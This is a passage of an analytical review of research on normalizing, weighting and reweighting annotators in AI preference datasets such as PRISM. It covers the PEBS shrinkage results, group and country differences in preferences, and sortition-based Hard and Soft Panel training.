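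where $\tau^2$ is how much the true values vary between annotators and $V_i$ is the noise in this annotator's estimate. With Raj's figures for PRISM, an annotator with 10 scores gets a weight of about 0.68 on the personal offset, and one with 50 scores gets about 0.91. If the first annotator appears to score 20 points above the population, PEBS adds about 13.5 points.

Raj tested the predictions on scores held out from 1,394 annotators. Error here is the root-mean-square error, in points on PRISM's 100-point scale.

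| Method | Error | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One slope and offset for everyone | 25.52 | baseline |
| Separate slope and offset, no shrinkage | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| PEBS | 23.33 | −8.58% |

The improvement fell to 7.55% when Raj predicted later scores from earlier ones, and to 5.88% when the test left out whole conversations. Shrinkage helped 71.9% of annotators and hurt 28.1%. It pulls annotators with few scores most strongly toward the average, so if they come mostly from underrepresented groups, it erases more of what is distinctive about them.

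Most of the gain comes from correcting offsets, which alone cut the error by 7.46%, while correcting slopes alone cut it by 0.74%. Correcting offsets improves predicted scores, but an annotator's offset cancels when the same person compares two responses. Only the slope correction in PEBS could therefore matter for a combined preference. Offsets and slopes vary mostly between individuals, and demographics explain very little of the variation.

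Pair accuracy, the share of preference pairs for which the model correctly predicts the annotator's choice, was 68.34% both with and without the individual corrections. Raj proves that a correction with a positive slope cannot change pair accuracy, because it preserves the order of any two responses. After shrinkage, all but one of the 1,394 annotators had positive slopes, and the exception was only slightly negative.

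The same argument extends to the combined ranking. If each annotator has a weight $w_i$, the sum of the corrected rewards is

$$\sum_i w_i\big(a_i \hat r(y) + b_i\big) = \Big(\sum_i w_i a_i\Big)\hat r(y) + \text{a constant}$$

PEBS gives every annotator a rescaled copy of the same reward model, so the combined reward ranks responses exactly as the shared model does, as long as the weighted slopes add up to a positive number. Normalization can change which response wins only if annotators have reward models that rank responses differently.

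The scale of the rewards can still affect policy training, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In one test on PRISM, a language model trained on uncorrected rewards collapsed once it had moved far enough from the starting model, while one trained on PEBS rewards did not.

### Relabeling improved accuracy, probably not through normalization

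Raj also used the corrected rewards to relabel PRISM's preference pairs and trained new models on the relabeled pairs with DPO. For annotators who were not in the training data, pair accuracy rose by 8.81 percentage points on Llama-3-8B, with one seed, and by an average of 12.90 points on Mistral-7B, over seven seeds. Accuracy improved with all seven Mistral seeds, and the confidence interval for the average gain was 11.97 to 13.82 points.

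These large gains probably don't come from putting annotators on a common scale. Because the corrected rewards keep the order of the original ones, the uncorrected reward model would have given almost every pair the same label as the corrected one. Relabeling does, however, replace people's noisy choices with a model's steadier judgments. Training another model on labels from the uncorrected rewards would show whether the slopes and offsets contributed anything.

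### Where PEBS failed

The clearest failures came from HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses scored for five qualities, including coherence and verbosity. The dataset does not include annotator identities, so Raj treated the five qualities as if they were annotators. He trained reward models on either the coherence or the verbosity scores and measured how much PEBS reduced the error in predicting coherence. A negative number means the error grew.

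| Base model | Trained on coherence | Trained on verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium-14B | +42.15% | +43.18% |
| Mistral-Small-22B | +19.99% | +41.83% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | −109.76% | +43.05% |
| Llama-3-8B | −171.16% | +42.53% |

The error nearly tripled on Llama. The Llama and Yi reward models gave almost the same prediction for every response, which leaves little variation for estimating a slope. Raj treats this as a symptom, not a proven cause. The Mistral result came from a single seed and could be due to chance.

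This matters less for PRISM than it might seem, because PRISM's annotators are people rather than qualities of a response. PEBS reduced the error for human annotators in both PRISM and PluriHarms, a set of harm ratings, with all three base models that Raj tried. PEBS also has trouble with coarse ratings. On MultiPref, whose annotators used a five-point scale, Raj's formula predicted an 18% improvement, but the actual improvement was 0.5%.

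### Do annotators differ in direction or in magnitude?

Normalization should matter most where annotators disagree about which response is better and the people on one side use a wider scale. Wojtowicz and colleagues provide some evidence on the first condition. They fitted a separate Bradley-Terry model to each person in four datasets, giving each feature of an option a positive or negative weight. Annotators can differ in direction, with some wanting more of a feature and others less, or in magnitude, with all wanting more of it but caring to different degrees.

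| Dataset | Choice | Main difference | Average majority margin | Accuracy of personal models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | Two patients | Magnitude | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| 412 Food Rescue | Two recipients of donated food | Magnitude | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Community Alignment | Two model responses | Direction | 0.60 | 74.5% |
| Moral Machine | Two groups of people in a car crash | Direction | 0.41 | 60.1% |

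Normalization could therefore decide which side wins on Moral Machine and Community Alignment. It should matter less on the kidney and food data, since an option that is better on every feature wins at any scale. It can still change the result when each option is better on a different feature. Suppose one person gives a patient 4 points for a unit of extra life and 1 point for a unit of waiting time, and another gives 0.5 and 1. Patient $x$ would gain one more unit of life than patient $y$, who has waited two units longer. The first person prefers $x$ by 2 points and the second prefers $y$ by 1.5, so $x$ wins the raw sum. If both sets of weights are scaled to the same length, $y$ wins.

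The split between direction and magnitude is also imprecise. The majority margin measures how lopsided the annotators' votes were, and votes on food donations were closer than votes on model responses. Some of the disagreement on Moral Machine may be noise. Its personal models had a log loss of 1.005 on held-out choices, worse than the 0.693 from assigning 50% to every choice. Each annotator in that test made only about 69 comparisons, few for estimating 20 weights. Community Alignment is the most relevant of the four to annotator weighting because it is the only one about language models.

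### How many choices would change?

Since 2017, researchers have combined individual preferences from Moral Machine, a website that asked millions of people whom a driverless car should save. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used 18 million comparisons to fit separate weights for each of 1.3 million people, summarized them in a single model, and checked that model against a Borda count. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) compared a combined model with voting rules and found that the model leaned toward majority opinions. Neither paper isolates the effect of normalization, because both compare an averaged model with votes rather than with the same average on another scale.

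*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) gives a way to estimate that effect. It represents each group's preferences as a vector of feature weights and scales every vector to length 1. If the differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction, two groups disagree on a share of choices equal to the angle between their vectors divided by 180 degrees. Two groups whose vectors are at a right angle disagree on half of all choices.

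Suppose a minority has 30% of the annotators, and its vector is at a right angle to the majority's and three times as long. Averaging the raw vectors lets the minority win 58% of the disputed choices. Scaling both vectors to length 1 first reduces this to 26%, slightly less than the minority's 30% share of annotators. Normalization changes about 16% of all choices in this example. The shortfall grows with the angle between the groups, and at 150 degrees the minority wins about one dispute in eight. Normalization stops a group from gaining influence by exaggerating how much it cares, but Feffer and colleagues show that a group can still gain by misreporting the direction of its preferences.

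Normalization may change fewer choices between real responses than this geometry predicts. In the simulation by Aouad and colleagues, the pooled vector was 63 degrees from the true average, which would imply disagreement on 35% of pairs, but the measured disagreement was about 13%. If the same ratio held in the minority example, normalization would change about 6% of choices instead of 16%, although the ratio could easily differ in another dataset.

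No study on arXiv appears to have normalized annotators' rewards on PRISM, combined them and counted the changed preferences over repeated seeds. PRISM makes this difficult because only one person judged each prompt. A researcher would first need a reward model that predicts how every annotator would rate the same responses and allows their rankings to differ. To attribute changed preferences to normalization, the researcher would then have to show that switching from raw to normalized sums changes more of them than refitting the model with another seed.

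## How far do preferences differ by group and country before training?

Reweighting can move support only as far as the groups differ, so the gap should be measured before training. Its size depends heavily on the material. European countries differ widely on political survey questions, while five large countries have similar preferences among everyday chatbot answers. Most of PRISM's regional samples are too small to show whether preferences differ by region.

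### Model rankings in PRISM

When they released PRISM in 2024, Kirk and colleagues tested whether groups of annotators prefer different models. They treated each pair of opening-turn responses as a contest won by the higher-scoring response, with scores within five points counted as a tie. They ranked the 21 models with a method related to the one Google first used to rank web pages. The method uses a random walk that starts at one model and repeatedly picks another at random. The walk moves there with a probability equal to the new model's share of wins in contests between the two, and otherwise stays put. A model's ranking score is the long-run share of time the walk spends at it.

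The models' ranking changed with the annotators' location. Google's palm-2 fell four places among Americans, llama-2-7b fell seven in Asia, and mistral-7b rose seven in Africa. These models date from 2023 and developers have since replaced them, so their order matters little now, but the size of the shifts still matters if the shifts were real.

Chance could account for much of it. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 annotators at random and ranked the models again, the top ten were nearly tied. All 1,246 people in the balanced subset supply 168 contests for each pair of models, while a sample of 100 supplies about 14 and a sample of 50 about seven. PRISM's groups from Asia and Africa are about that small. The moves above are also among the largest for any of the 21 models, and the largest moves in small samples tend to be partly due to chance. The American result is probably more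 reliable because it is based on more people.

*PLURAL* (2026), a newer multi-country dataset about values, leaves PRISM out of its comparisons because PRISM has only nine people from Japan, one each from Brazil and Malaysia, and none from Zimbabwe. These samples are too small to train a model for any of those countries.

Conversation type also mattered, with zephyr-7b favored on controversial subjects and claude-2 in unguided chats. This effect is easier to trust, because differences in who took part can't explain it in the balanced subset. Kirk and colleagues also compared PRISM with Chatbot Arena, using the 14 models that appear in both and drawing 80 contests per pair of models from each. OpenAI's GPT models ranked significantly lower in PRISM, and zephyr-7b ranked higher. Chatbot Arena has different users, but it also has many more coding and practical prompts, so the comparison can't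 show how much of the difference comes from the users and how much from the prompts.

The method of combining the scores mattered less. Normalizing each person's scores first gave practically the same ranking of models as the raw scores, and other ways of counting the contests mostly changed the order of models in the middle.

### Putting two regions' preferences into words

The original paper did not explain why annotators from one region liked mistral-7b or why those from another disliked llama-2-7b. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues tried to find out in *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024). Their method shows a language model a preference pair and asks for rules that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It then merges similar rules, tests how often a language model following each rule makes the same choices as the annotators, and keeps the best few as a "constitution".

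The PRISM experiment used 30 pairs in which the first group had preferred mistral-7b to another model, and 80 in which the second group had rejected llama-2-7b. The first group's constitutions favored concise answers, and the second group's often asked for more detailed descriptions. Over six seeds, each group's constitution reproduced that group's choices better than either the other group's constitution or a language model with no constitution.

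That is weak evidence about the regions. Findeis and colleagues had too few pairs to hold any out for testing, so they scored each constitution on the pairs that had produced it. The way they picked the pairs is a bigger problem. Mistral-7b won all 30, so any trait that distinguishes its answers from other models' would look like an annotator preference. Annotators in other regions who chose mistral-7b might have produced the same rules. A fairer test would also include pairs that mistral-7b lost and compare how several regions judged them.

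The concise-answer finding does at least run against the general preference for longer responses. In the same paper, a rule to pick the overly long response matched 57.7% of the PRISM choices it applied to. Kirk and colleagues found that an extra 100 characters was associated with a score about 2.7 points higher. Findeis and colleagues warn that several constitutions may fit the same data equally well, and that a good fit does not show why people chose as they did.

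### Letting a small group choose for everyone

Kirk and colleagues also tested how letting a small group of annotators decide affects the wider public. They had a sample of people choose its favorite among the 21 existing models, meaning the one with the highest average rating, and then imposed that choice on a larger population. This was a substitute for the ideal test, which would train a model on one group's feedback and measure how well it served everyone else. The samples had 10, 20, 50 or 100 people drawn from a whole national sample, or 100 men, 100 White people or 100 people over 45. They repeated the random draws many times for both the United States and the United Kingdom.

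They measured welfare in two ways: the average rating the population had given the chosen model, and how often people had picked it when it was among their opening responses. The second measure does not depend on how people use the slider.

Smaller samples were more likely to choose a model that the population liked less. Samples of American men served the American population worse than mixed samples of the same size, and narrow samples generally lowered the welfare of the people they left out. However, samples of 100 White Americans seemed to serve the population as a whole better than representative samples did, while leaving non-White people worse off. A developer who compared these two kinds of sample by average satisfaction alone would choose the White samples. White people are overrepresented in PRISM's American sample, which shifts the population average toward their preferences, but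 even without this an average can rise while a minority becomes worse off.

No model won a majority of the comparisons it appeared in. The model Americans chose most often won 45% of the time, well above the 25% expected from picking at random among four responses.

The British results were similar, as were the results after Kirk and colleagues estimated ratings for models that people had not seen. But their national samples are small, and a group may have picked a model because it suited the group's conversations rather than its values. Choosing among finished models is also cruder than training, because a small change in the sample can only keep or replace the favorite, while a small change in annotator weights can shift a model's rewards slightly.

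### Disagreement within countries and between them

Two people often score the same answer very differently. Kirk and colleagues found 40 cases in which different annotators had typed the same prompt and received the same response word for word. The highest and lowest scores were 35 points apart on average. One model answered "Does God exist?" with just "yes" and received scores of 71, 17 and 17. In 44 other cases, a single person scored two or more identical responses, and those scores differed by 5.8 points on average, with a median of 1.

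Much of the 35 points must come from how people use the slider. Eight people rated the same friendly reply to "hello" anywhere from 21 to 100, though there seems to be little in it to disagree about. Differences in annotators' average ratings would alone put two random people about 13 points apart. The 5.8 points probably understate how much one person's ratings of the same response vary, because nearly all of those identical responses appeared side by side. But some real disagreement must remain, and none of it depends on comparing countries.

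*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of disagreement in the survey that led to the Community Alignment dataset. The polling firm YouGov recruited nationally representative samples from the dataset's five countries, 15,000 people in total. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four responses in a local language. The researchers wrote three of the responses to differ in values, one at each end of a scale and one in between. The fourth was an ordinary answer from a Llama model.

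Most of the prompts used two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to individual self-expression. These scales capture the main differences in values found in that survey, but they did not account for significant variation between countries in people's choices of chatbot answers. Within each of the five countries, scores clustered around the balanced answer, with a substantial share of people clearly at each end.

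Some of the spread within each country is noise. Seventy percent of the prompts used these scales, so each person judged about 14 such prompts, or perhaps seven per scale. If someone chose at random among the three written answers on seven prompts, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.15 around the midpoint, on a scale from 0 to 1. These errors average out over the roughly 3,000 people in each country, so the similarity between countries is better established than the exact amount of disagreement within them.

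Changing country weights can change a model's preferences only if the countries differ from one another. If every country splits 50 to 50 over a response, people disagree as much as possible, but reweighting the countries changes nothing. Disagreement within countries brings the overall split close to even, where a gap between countries can let new weights change the majority.

### PRISM's responses may hide differences

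A gap between groups can also go unseen if annotators are never shown the answers they would disagree about. Zhang and colleagues gave 21 language models the survey's prompts and found that, in English, the models almost always gave secular, self-expressive answers. Only 41% of people's scores fell in the range that the models covered. A set of four ordinary responses contained no traditional answer, or no security-minded one, in 60% to 80% of cases.

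They then tried to teach values to two Llama models using PRISM's prompts. A GPT-4o judge replaced the human choices and always picked the response closer to one chosen value, such as tradition. This simulates annotators who all agree on what they want. The judge preferred models trained on PRISM's original responses to the untrained ones only about as often as chance. When the training data instead had four deliberately varied responses to each prompt, all written by one model, the judge preferred the trained models roughly 70% to 90% of the time.

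Reweighting cannot fix this. Even if a thousand religious annotators had all the weight in PRISM, their choices would teach a model little about religion if the responses they compared rarely differed in how religious they were. PRISM's designers also told its models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, which leaves less room for differences in values to show. The judge matched hand labels only 78% to 86% of the time, but it made the same kinds of mistakes on every dataset, so its errors can't easily explain the contrast.

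A preference gap measured on Community Alignment could be larger than the gap on answers a chatbot would actually give, because the dataset's varied responses bring out differences that people might rarely meet in ordinary use.

### How much of the variation follows demographic lines?

Raj used analysis of variance to measure how much of the variation in PRISM annotators' slopes and offsets from PEBS lies between groups defined by age, gender, region, education, political orientation and English fluency. After correction for the number of tests, only the link between gender and offset remained significant, and gender explained 1.8% of the variance in offsets. Assuming equal numbers of men and women, that is a gap of roughly 3 points on the 100-point scale, while individuals' offsets have a standard deviation of about 11.

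Raj concludes that the differences belong to individuals and not to demographic groups. This is a fair conclusion about how people use a slider, but it has much less bearing on which responses they prefer, because a person's offset doesn't affect how they compare responses. People of different religions could have the same typical slopes and offsets and still want opposite answers about abortion. Raj's six attributes also leave out religion and ethnicity, which PRISM records.

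Group membership can explain little of the variance in preferences even when the gap between groups matters. Suppose there are two equally large groups, one favoring a response by 56% to 44% and the other opposing it by the same margin. Two people from the same group disagree 49.3% of the time, and two people from different groups disagree 50.7% of the time. Group membership explains only 1.4% of the variance in their choices, yet the groups are 12 points apart. Because their average is exactly 50%, giving either group more weight decides which response wins. In a near-tie like this, the share of variance explained is the square of the gap, so 1.8% would correspond to a gap of about 13 points.

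A survey of Europeans found much larger shares. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put questions about values and opinions from the European Social Survey to ten language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek. They then scored how close each model's answers came to those of each of 50,116 survey respondents in 30 countries.

| What the prediction used | Share of variance in agreement explained, by model |
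|---|---|
| Country alone | 7.3% to 27.8% |
| Country and 15 social and demographic attributes | 27.8% to 42.8% |

Country alone explained at least about as much as all 15 attributes together, which included education, income, occupation and religion. Among countries, average agreement differed most between Sweden and Bulgaria, by 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Among religious groups, the largest gap was 0.05, with Protestants closest to the models and Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians furthest away.

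Wightman and colleagues also reweighted each country's respondents so that every country had the same demographic mix. The spread between country averages shrank by only 1% to 15%, depending on the model. A Bulgarian sample reweighted to match Sweden's ages, incomes and education levels would still give answers much like those of the original Bulgarian sample. So correcting only the age or education mix within a sample will leave most of the gap between countries, at least for opinions like these.

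The contrast with PRISM is smaller than it looks. Each European's score averages dozens of answers, which cancels much of the noise in any single answer, so country can explain a larger share of the variation. The survey also asks about politics directly. When Wightman and colleagues used only the 21 questions about abstract personal values, country explained much less for most of the models. That fits the Community Alignment survey, where broad value scales hardly separated countries on everyday prompts. Wightman and colleagues suspect that questions about gender equality and same-sex couples cause some of the religious differences, because the models either support equal rights or refuse to answer.

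Averages over all subjects can hide large gaps on a few of them. If two groups differ by 30 points on a tenth of the prompts and agree on the rest, their average difference is only 3 points. Moving 20 points of weight from one group to the other would still shift support by 6 points on the prompts where they differ. An experimenter who counted changes over a whole test set might see almost none, even if the model's answers on one subject had changed noticeably. Survey opinions also differ from preferences between responses. Someone who opposes same-sex marriage may still prefer a chatbot that stays neutral about it.

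### Whose opinions do reward models already match?

Groups also differ in how well existing reward models fit them. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) audited seven open reward models without further training. Yang turned PRISM and OpinionQA, a collection of American opinion polls, into multiple-choice questions and had each model score every possible answer. The softmax function converted those scores into percentages, as if the model were a population choosing among the answers. Yang then measured how closely these percentages matched each group's actual answers, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

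On PRISM, the match with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 for one reward model to 0.930 for another, and it depended more on the model than on the group. Part of that range may come from the size of the rewards, because doubling every reward makes the percentages more lopsided without changing the model's ranking. Yang puts more weight on the order of the groups because training depends on which response gets the higher reward.

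The models ranked the groups in a fairly consistent order. On OpinionQA, the average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings. Agreement was strongest for income (0.91) and political party (0.83), and weak for ethnicity (0.3) and US citizenship (0.05). Three of the seven models come from the same project, OpenAssistant, so some of the agreement is unsurprising.

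The seven models best matched less-educated people from the American South. Wightman and colleagues found nearly the opposite in Europe, where language models best matched richer and better-educated people. The two studies used different kinds of models, countries and questions, so neither pattern looks like a general rule about which groups AI systems match best.

An audit like this can show that a reward model fits one group better than another, but not whose feedback caused the difference. The difference could come from the annotators, from the text used to train the model before any feedback, or from the responses that developers chose to compare. Yang also tried steering the reward models by describing the target group in the prompt, and found that this was not enough to overcome their biases.

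## What happens when annotators are reweighted to match a population?

A developer can change whose feedback a reward model learns from, instead of steering the finished model with a prompt. In a February 2026 preprint, Sana and colleagues did this with PRISM, trying to make its annotators resemble the US adult population. When they kept all 1,394 annotators and gave more weight to people from underrepresented groups, the trained model's answers beat those of ordinary pooled training 52.0% of the time. When they trained on only 145 annotators, selected by lottery to match the same population, the model won 61.8% of the time. Both methods aim for the same mix of people, so most of the gap between them probably has another cause.

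### From quotas to weights

Citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public study an issue and make recommendations, choose their members by lottery, a method called sortition. Organizers invite thousands of people at random, and those who agree to take part form a pool for the lottery. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) reports that this pool tends to be far from representative because, for example, college graduates accept more often. Organizers correct for this with quotas, such as requiring a 40-person panel to have between 19 and 21 women.

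Quotas give people unequal chances of selection. Suppose 80 college graduates and 20 other people volunteer for a 10-person panel that must have five of each. A graduate has a 5 in 80 chance, or 6.25%, and anyone else has a 5 in 20 chance, or 25%. These chances, called inclusion probabilities, can serve as annotator weights because they are higher for people who are scarce in the pool.

When quotas cover several attributes, many lotteries can satisfy them, and each gives individuals different chances of selection. Sana and colleagues used LEXIMIN, an algorithm from Flanigan and colleagues that makes the lowest chance as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. In one real assembly with 312 volunteers for 35 seats, an equal lottery would have given each person an 11.2% chance. An older algorithm left some volunteers with a chance of 0.32% or less, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at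 least 6.7%.

LEXIMIN does less to limit the highest selection probabilities. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) contrasts it with Minimax, a rule that controls the highest probabilities but often leaves many people with no chance of selection. High probabilities matter more in training than in an assembly, because an annotator weighted by a high inclusion probability has a lot of influence on the model, while every assembly member has one seat regardless of how likely they were to be selected.

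### Hard Panel and Soft Panel

Sana and colleagues set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, using census survey data for most of them and a Pew survey for religion. Each group's share of the panel had to be within 10% of its share of American adults, so a group that makes up half the population could fill between 66 and 79 of the 145 seats. They set no quotas for people who answered "Other" or "Prefer not to say". No panel larger than 145 could satisfy the quotas.

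Like raking, these quotas cover one attribute at a time. A panel could have the right number of women and the right number of people over 65 without including any women over 65.

Age shows roughly how uneven the weights are. Kirk and colleagues counted 106 people aged 65 or older among PRISM's 1,500 recruits. About a fifth of American adults are that old, so a panel of 145 needs around 29 of them. Their average inclusion probability is about 27%, compared with about 9% for younger annotators, so they count about three times as much on average.

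Let $\pi_i$ be annotator $i$'s inclusion probability, $k$ the panel size, and $L_i$ the average loss on that annotator's pairs, as before. Hard Panel draws a single panel $S$ and trains only on its members' pairs, with equal weight for each member. Soft Panel trains on everyone's pairs and weights each annotator by inclusion probability:

$$L_{\text{hard}}(S) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in S} L_i, \qquad L_{\text{soft}} = \frac{\sum_i \pi_i L_i}{\sum_i \pi_i}$$

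The two losses are equal on average. If the lottery ran many times, annotator $i$ would sit on a share $\pi_i$ of the panels. On each of those panels the annotator adds $L_i/k$ to the loss, and on the others nothing, for an average of $\pi_i L_i/k$. Adding up all the annotators gives

$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[L_{\text{hard}}(S)\big] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \pi_i L_i$$

Every panel has exactly $k$ members, so the inclusion probabilities add up to $k$, and the right-hand side is the Soft Panel loss.

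A single panel can still be far from the average. If the population splits evenly over a response and each of 145 panelists has one vote, the panel's support has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Soft Panel should vary less. Its inclusion probabilities add up to 145 and none can exceed 1, so its effective sample size is at least 145 and probably much higher, though Sana and colleagues do not report how concentrated the weights are.

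### How they trained and compared the models

In their main experiment, Sana and colleagues compared five versions of Llama-3.1-8B. They left one without further training and trained each of the others with DPO on a different set of data, either all the pairs, the Hard Panel, the Soft Panel, or US-Rep, PRISM's rebalanced subset of 230 Americans. Kirk and colleagues balanced US-Rep only by age, ethnicity and gender, so it matches the population on fewer attributes than the Hard Panel. Sana and colleagues started from a Llama model without chat training so that other people's feedback would not affect the results. They repeated the experiment with models of 1 and 3 billion parameters.

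Each trained model received 3,538 updates, enough to go through the full dataset twice at about 32 pairs per update. To reach the same number with less data, the smaller sets had to repeat their pairs many more times:

| Training set | Annotators | Preference pairs | Average uses of each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 |
| US-Rep | 230 | 9,541 | about 12 |
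| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | about 20 |

The test measured how well the models' answers followed a "constitution" of 75 clauses from *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). In that project, about 1,000 American adults, broadly representative by age, gender, income and geography, created the constitution by proposing 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes on them. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause, 3,000 in all, and every model answered them. GPT-5.2 then ranked the five answers to each question from best to worst five times, with the answers in a new random order each time, which produced 15,000 rankings.

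GPT-5.2 ranked the answers fairly consistently, with an average rank correlation of 0.776 between two of its rankings of the same answers. No one compared its rankings with human rankings.

The constitution is also a loose measure of what Americans in particular want. It heavily emphasizes objectivity and impartiality, and more than half of its principles encourage good qualities, such as "Choose the response that is most friendly". People in most countries would probably agree with these principles. A model could score well on many clauses just by learning more about being a chat assistant, whoever trained it.

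### The results

In each ranking, the best answer gets 4 points and the worst gets 0, so the average score is 2.

| Model | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 2.328 | 2.393 | 2.459 |
| US-Rep | 2.171 | 2.151 | 2.118 |
| Soft Panel | 1.880 | 1.882 | 2.006 |
| All pairs, unweighted | 1.842 | 1.837 | 1.930 |
| Untrained | 1.779 | 1.737 | 1.488 |

The order is the same at every size. Head to head at 8B, with 95% intervals in parentheses:

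- Soft Panel beat unweighted training 52.0% of the time (50.6% to 53.4%).
- Hard Panel beat unweighted training 61.8% of the time (60.2% to 63.4%).
- Hard Panel beat US-Rep 57.6% of the time (56.1% to 59.2%).

The results only partly support Sana and colleagues' conclusion that the advantage of representative panels grows with model size. From 1B to 3B to 8B, Soft Panel's lead over unweighted training grows from 0.038 to 0.045 to 0.076 points, and Hard Panel's lead over US-Rep also grows. But Hard Panel's lead over unweighted training rises from 0.486 to 0.556 and then falls to 0.529, and US-Rep's lead over unweighted training shrinks from 0.329 to 0.188. Three sizes are also too few to establish a trend, especially since the 8B model comes from a different Llama release than the smaller two.

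They combined the rankings in six ways, including Borda scores and a Bradley-Terry model, and Hard Panel came first each time. This is evidence that the result doesn't depend on the scoring rule. But all six methods use the same rankings of the same five models, so they can't show whether a second round of training would produce the same order.

### Why did 145 annotators do so well?

Something besides matching the population must explain most of Hard Panel's lead over unweighted training. Soft Panel has the same loss on average as Hard Panel, with nearly ten times as many annotators and ten times as many pairs, so it should have done about as well if matching were the reason. But it gained only about a seventh of that lead at 8B and less than a tenth at the smaller sizes.

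Repetition is one possible explanation. Among the trained models, the ranking follows the number of times each pair appeared in training, with Hard Panel first at about 20 and US-Rep second at about 12. At 1B, two passes through all the pairs raised the untrained model's score by 0.06, while 20 passes through the Hard Panel's pairs raised it by 0.55. A model with no chat training might learn the basics of answering a question better from seeing the same examples many times than from seeing ten times as many examples twice. But it might also memorize its data, so repetition could help or hurt.

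Sana and colleagues recognized part of this problem. They measured how far training had moved each model's parameters from their starting values and found that Hard Panel had moved 15% farther than unweighted training, and US-Rep 21% farther. They then retrained both to make the distances similar, using 2,200 updates for Hard Panel and 2,100 for US-Rep. The models ranked in the same order, but Hard Panel's lead over US-Rep fell from 0.341 to 0.315 points, and its lead over unweighted training from 0.529 to 0.497.

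That makes it unlikely that Hard Panel won only because its parameters had moved farther. But even with 2,200 updates, the model saw each Hard Panel pair about 12 times, so the check does not rule out repetition as the cause.

The lottery may also have happened to pick a good panel. Some annotators are more careful than others, and 145 people could include an unusual number of careful ones. Sana and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over several panels would reduce the variance, but they drew only one, in keeping with the analogy to a citizens' assembly, which meets only once. Repeating the experiment at three model sizes doesn't rule out a lucky draw if all three used the same panel.

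Sana and colleagues suggest a different explanation for Hard Panel's win over US-Rep. LEXIMIN keeps people in scarce groups from having almost no chance of selection, and it gives people with identical demographics identical chances. They think this could improve coverage of neglected viewpoints and reduce the influence of individual quirks. But these are properties of the lottery as a whole. The panel it drew is 145 people who meet the quotas, and a much less fair algorithm could have drawn the same people.

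Training on random panels would test these explanations. A team could draw several sets of 145 annotators without quotas, train a model on each for the same number of updates, and measure how often these models beat the unweighted model. If they won about 60% of the time, Hard Panel's result would have little to do with representation. The preprint mentions random panels as a baseline but gives no results for a model trained on one.

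### What is behind Soft Panel's two points?

Soft Panel is a much cleaner test of annotator weights because it uses the same pairs as unweighted training, each about twice, and it moved the model's parameters almost the same distance. It also beat unweighted training at all three model sizes. This is mild evidence of a real effect, since it would happen about one time in eight if the weights made no difference.

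Even if the effect is real, demographic balance may not be the cause, because Soft Panel changes two things at once. It gives more weight to scarce groups, and it stops annotators with many pairs from counting more than annotators with few. Sana and colleagues did not train a model with equal weight for every annotator, which would have separated the two effects, so the second change could account for the whole two-point lead.

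The experiment may understate what the weights can do. The software divides by the total weight in each batch, so a batch of mostly low-weight annotators moves the model about as much as a batch of mostly high-weight ones. With one pair per batch, the weights would cancel out completely. With about 32 pairs, the distortion is probably small, unless the software splits each batch into smaller pieces and divides within each piece.

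The interval around 52.0% comes from resampling the questions, so it reflects how the result might change with other questions, but not with another training seed or, for Hard Panel, another panel. Sana and colleagues report no repeated seeds. Even for the questions, the interval may be too narrow, since there are 40 per clause and answers to questions about the same clause probably resemble each other. The interval would include 50% if the true uncertainty were a little over 1.4 times as large.

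The retraining experiment accidentally shows how much the measurements can vary. Sana and colleagues retrained only Hard Panel and US-Rep, then had GPT-5.2 rank all five models again. Soft Panel's lead over unweighted training fell from 0.076 to 0.066 points, although neither model had changed. Its lead in Bradley-Terry score fell by more than a third, from 0.087 to 0.054, which is like a win rate falling from 52.2% to 51.3%. A different set of competitors and a new round of judging were enough to cause these drops.

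Answer length could account for some of the rest. GPT-5.2 preferred the longer of two answers 53.7% of the time. Sana and colleagues reasonably say that this preference can't explain the main ranking, but it is larger than Soft Panel's advantage. Length alone would give Soft Panel a 52% win rate if its answers were the longer ones about 77% of the time. That would be a big difference between two models with the same training data, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The preprint doesn't give average lengths for each model.

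The test shows whether the new weights moved the model toward the constitution on balance, but its 52% win rate doesn't show how many preferences they changed. Two models could each win half the time if they answered every question differently, or if they gave nearly identical answers and differed on only a few.

### Most of the panel lived outside the United States

Sana and colleagues set no quota for country and drew from every country to have enough people to fill the other quotas. Of the 145 people on the Hard Panel, 56 (39%) were in the United States and 27 were in the United Kingdom. The panel is still more American than PRISM as a whole, where about 23% of recruits were born in the United States. This is probably a side effect of the quotas, since people with a typically American combination of religion, ethnicity and age are easier to find in America.

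For a model meant to reflect American adults, this is a serious limitation. In Wightman and colleagues' survey analysis, giving European countries the same demographic mix left most of the gap between them. If that holds here, the 89 panelists from other countries would keep most of their countries' distinctive opinions, however closely their ages and incomes match those of Americans. Country probably matters less for everyday requests, where Zhang and colleagues found that people in five countries chose similar answers.

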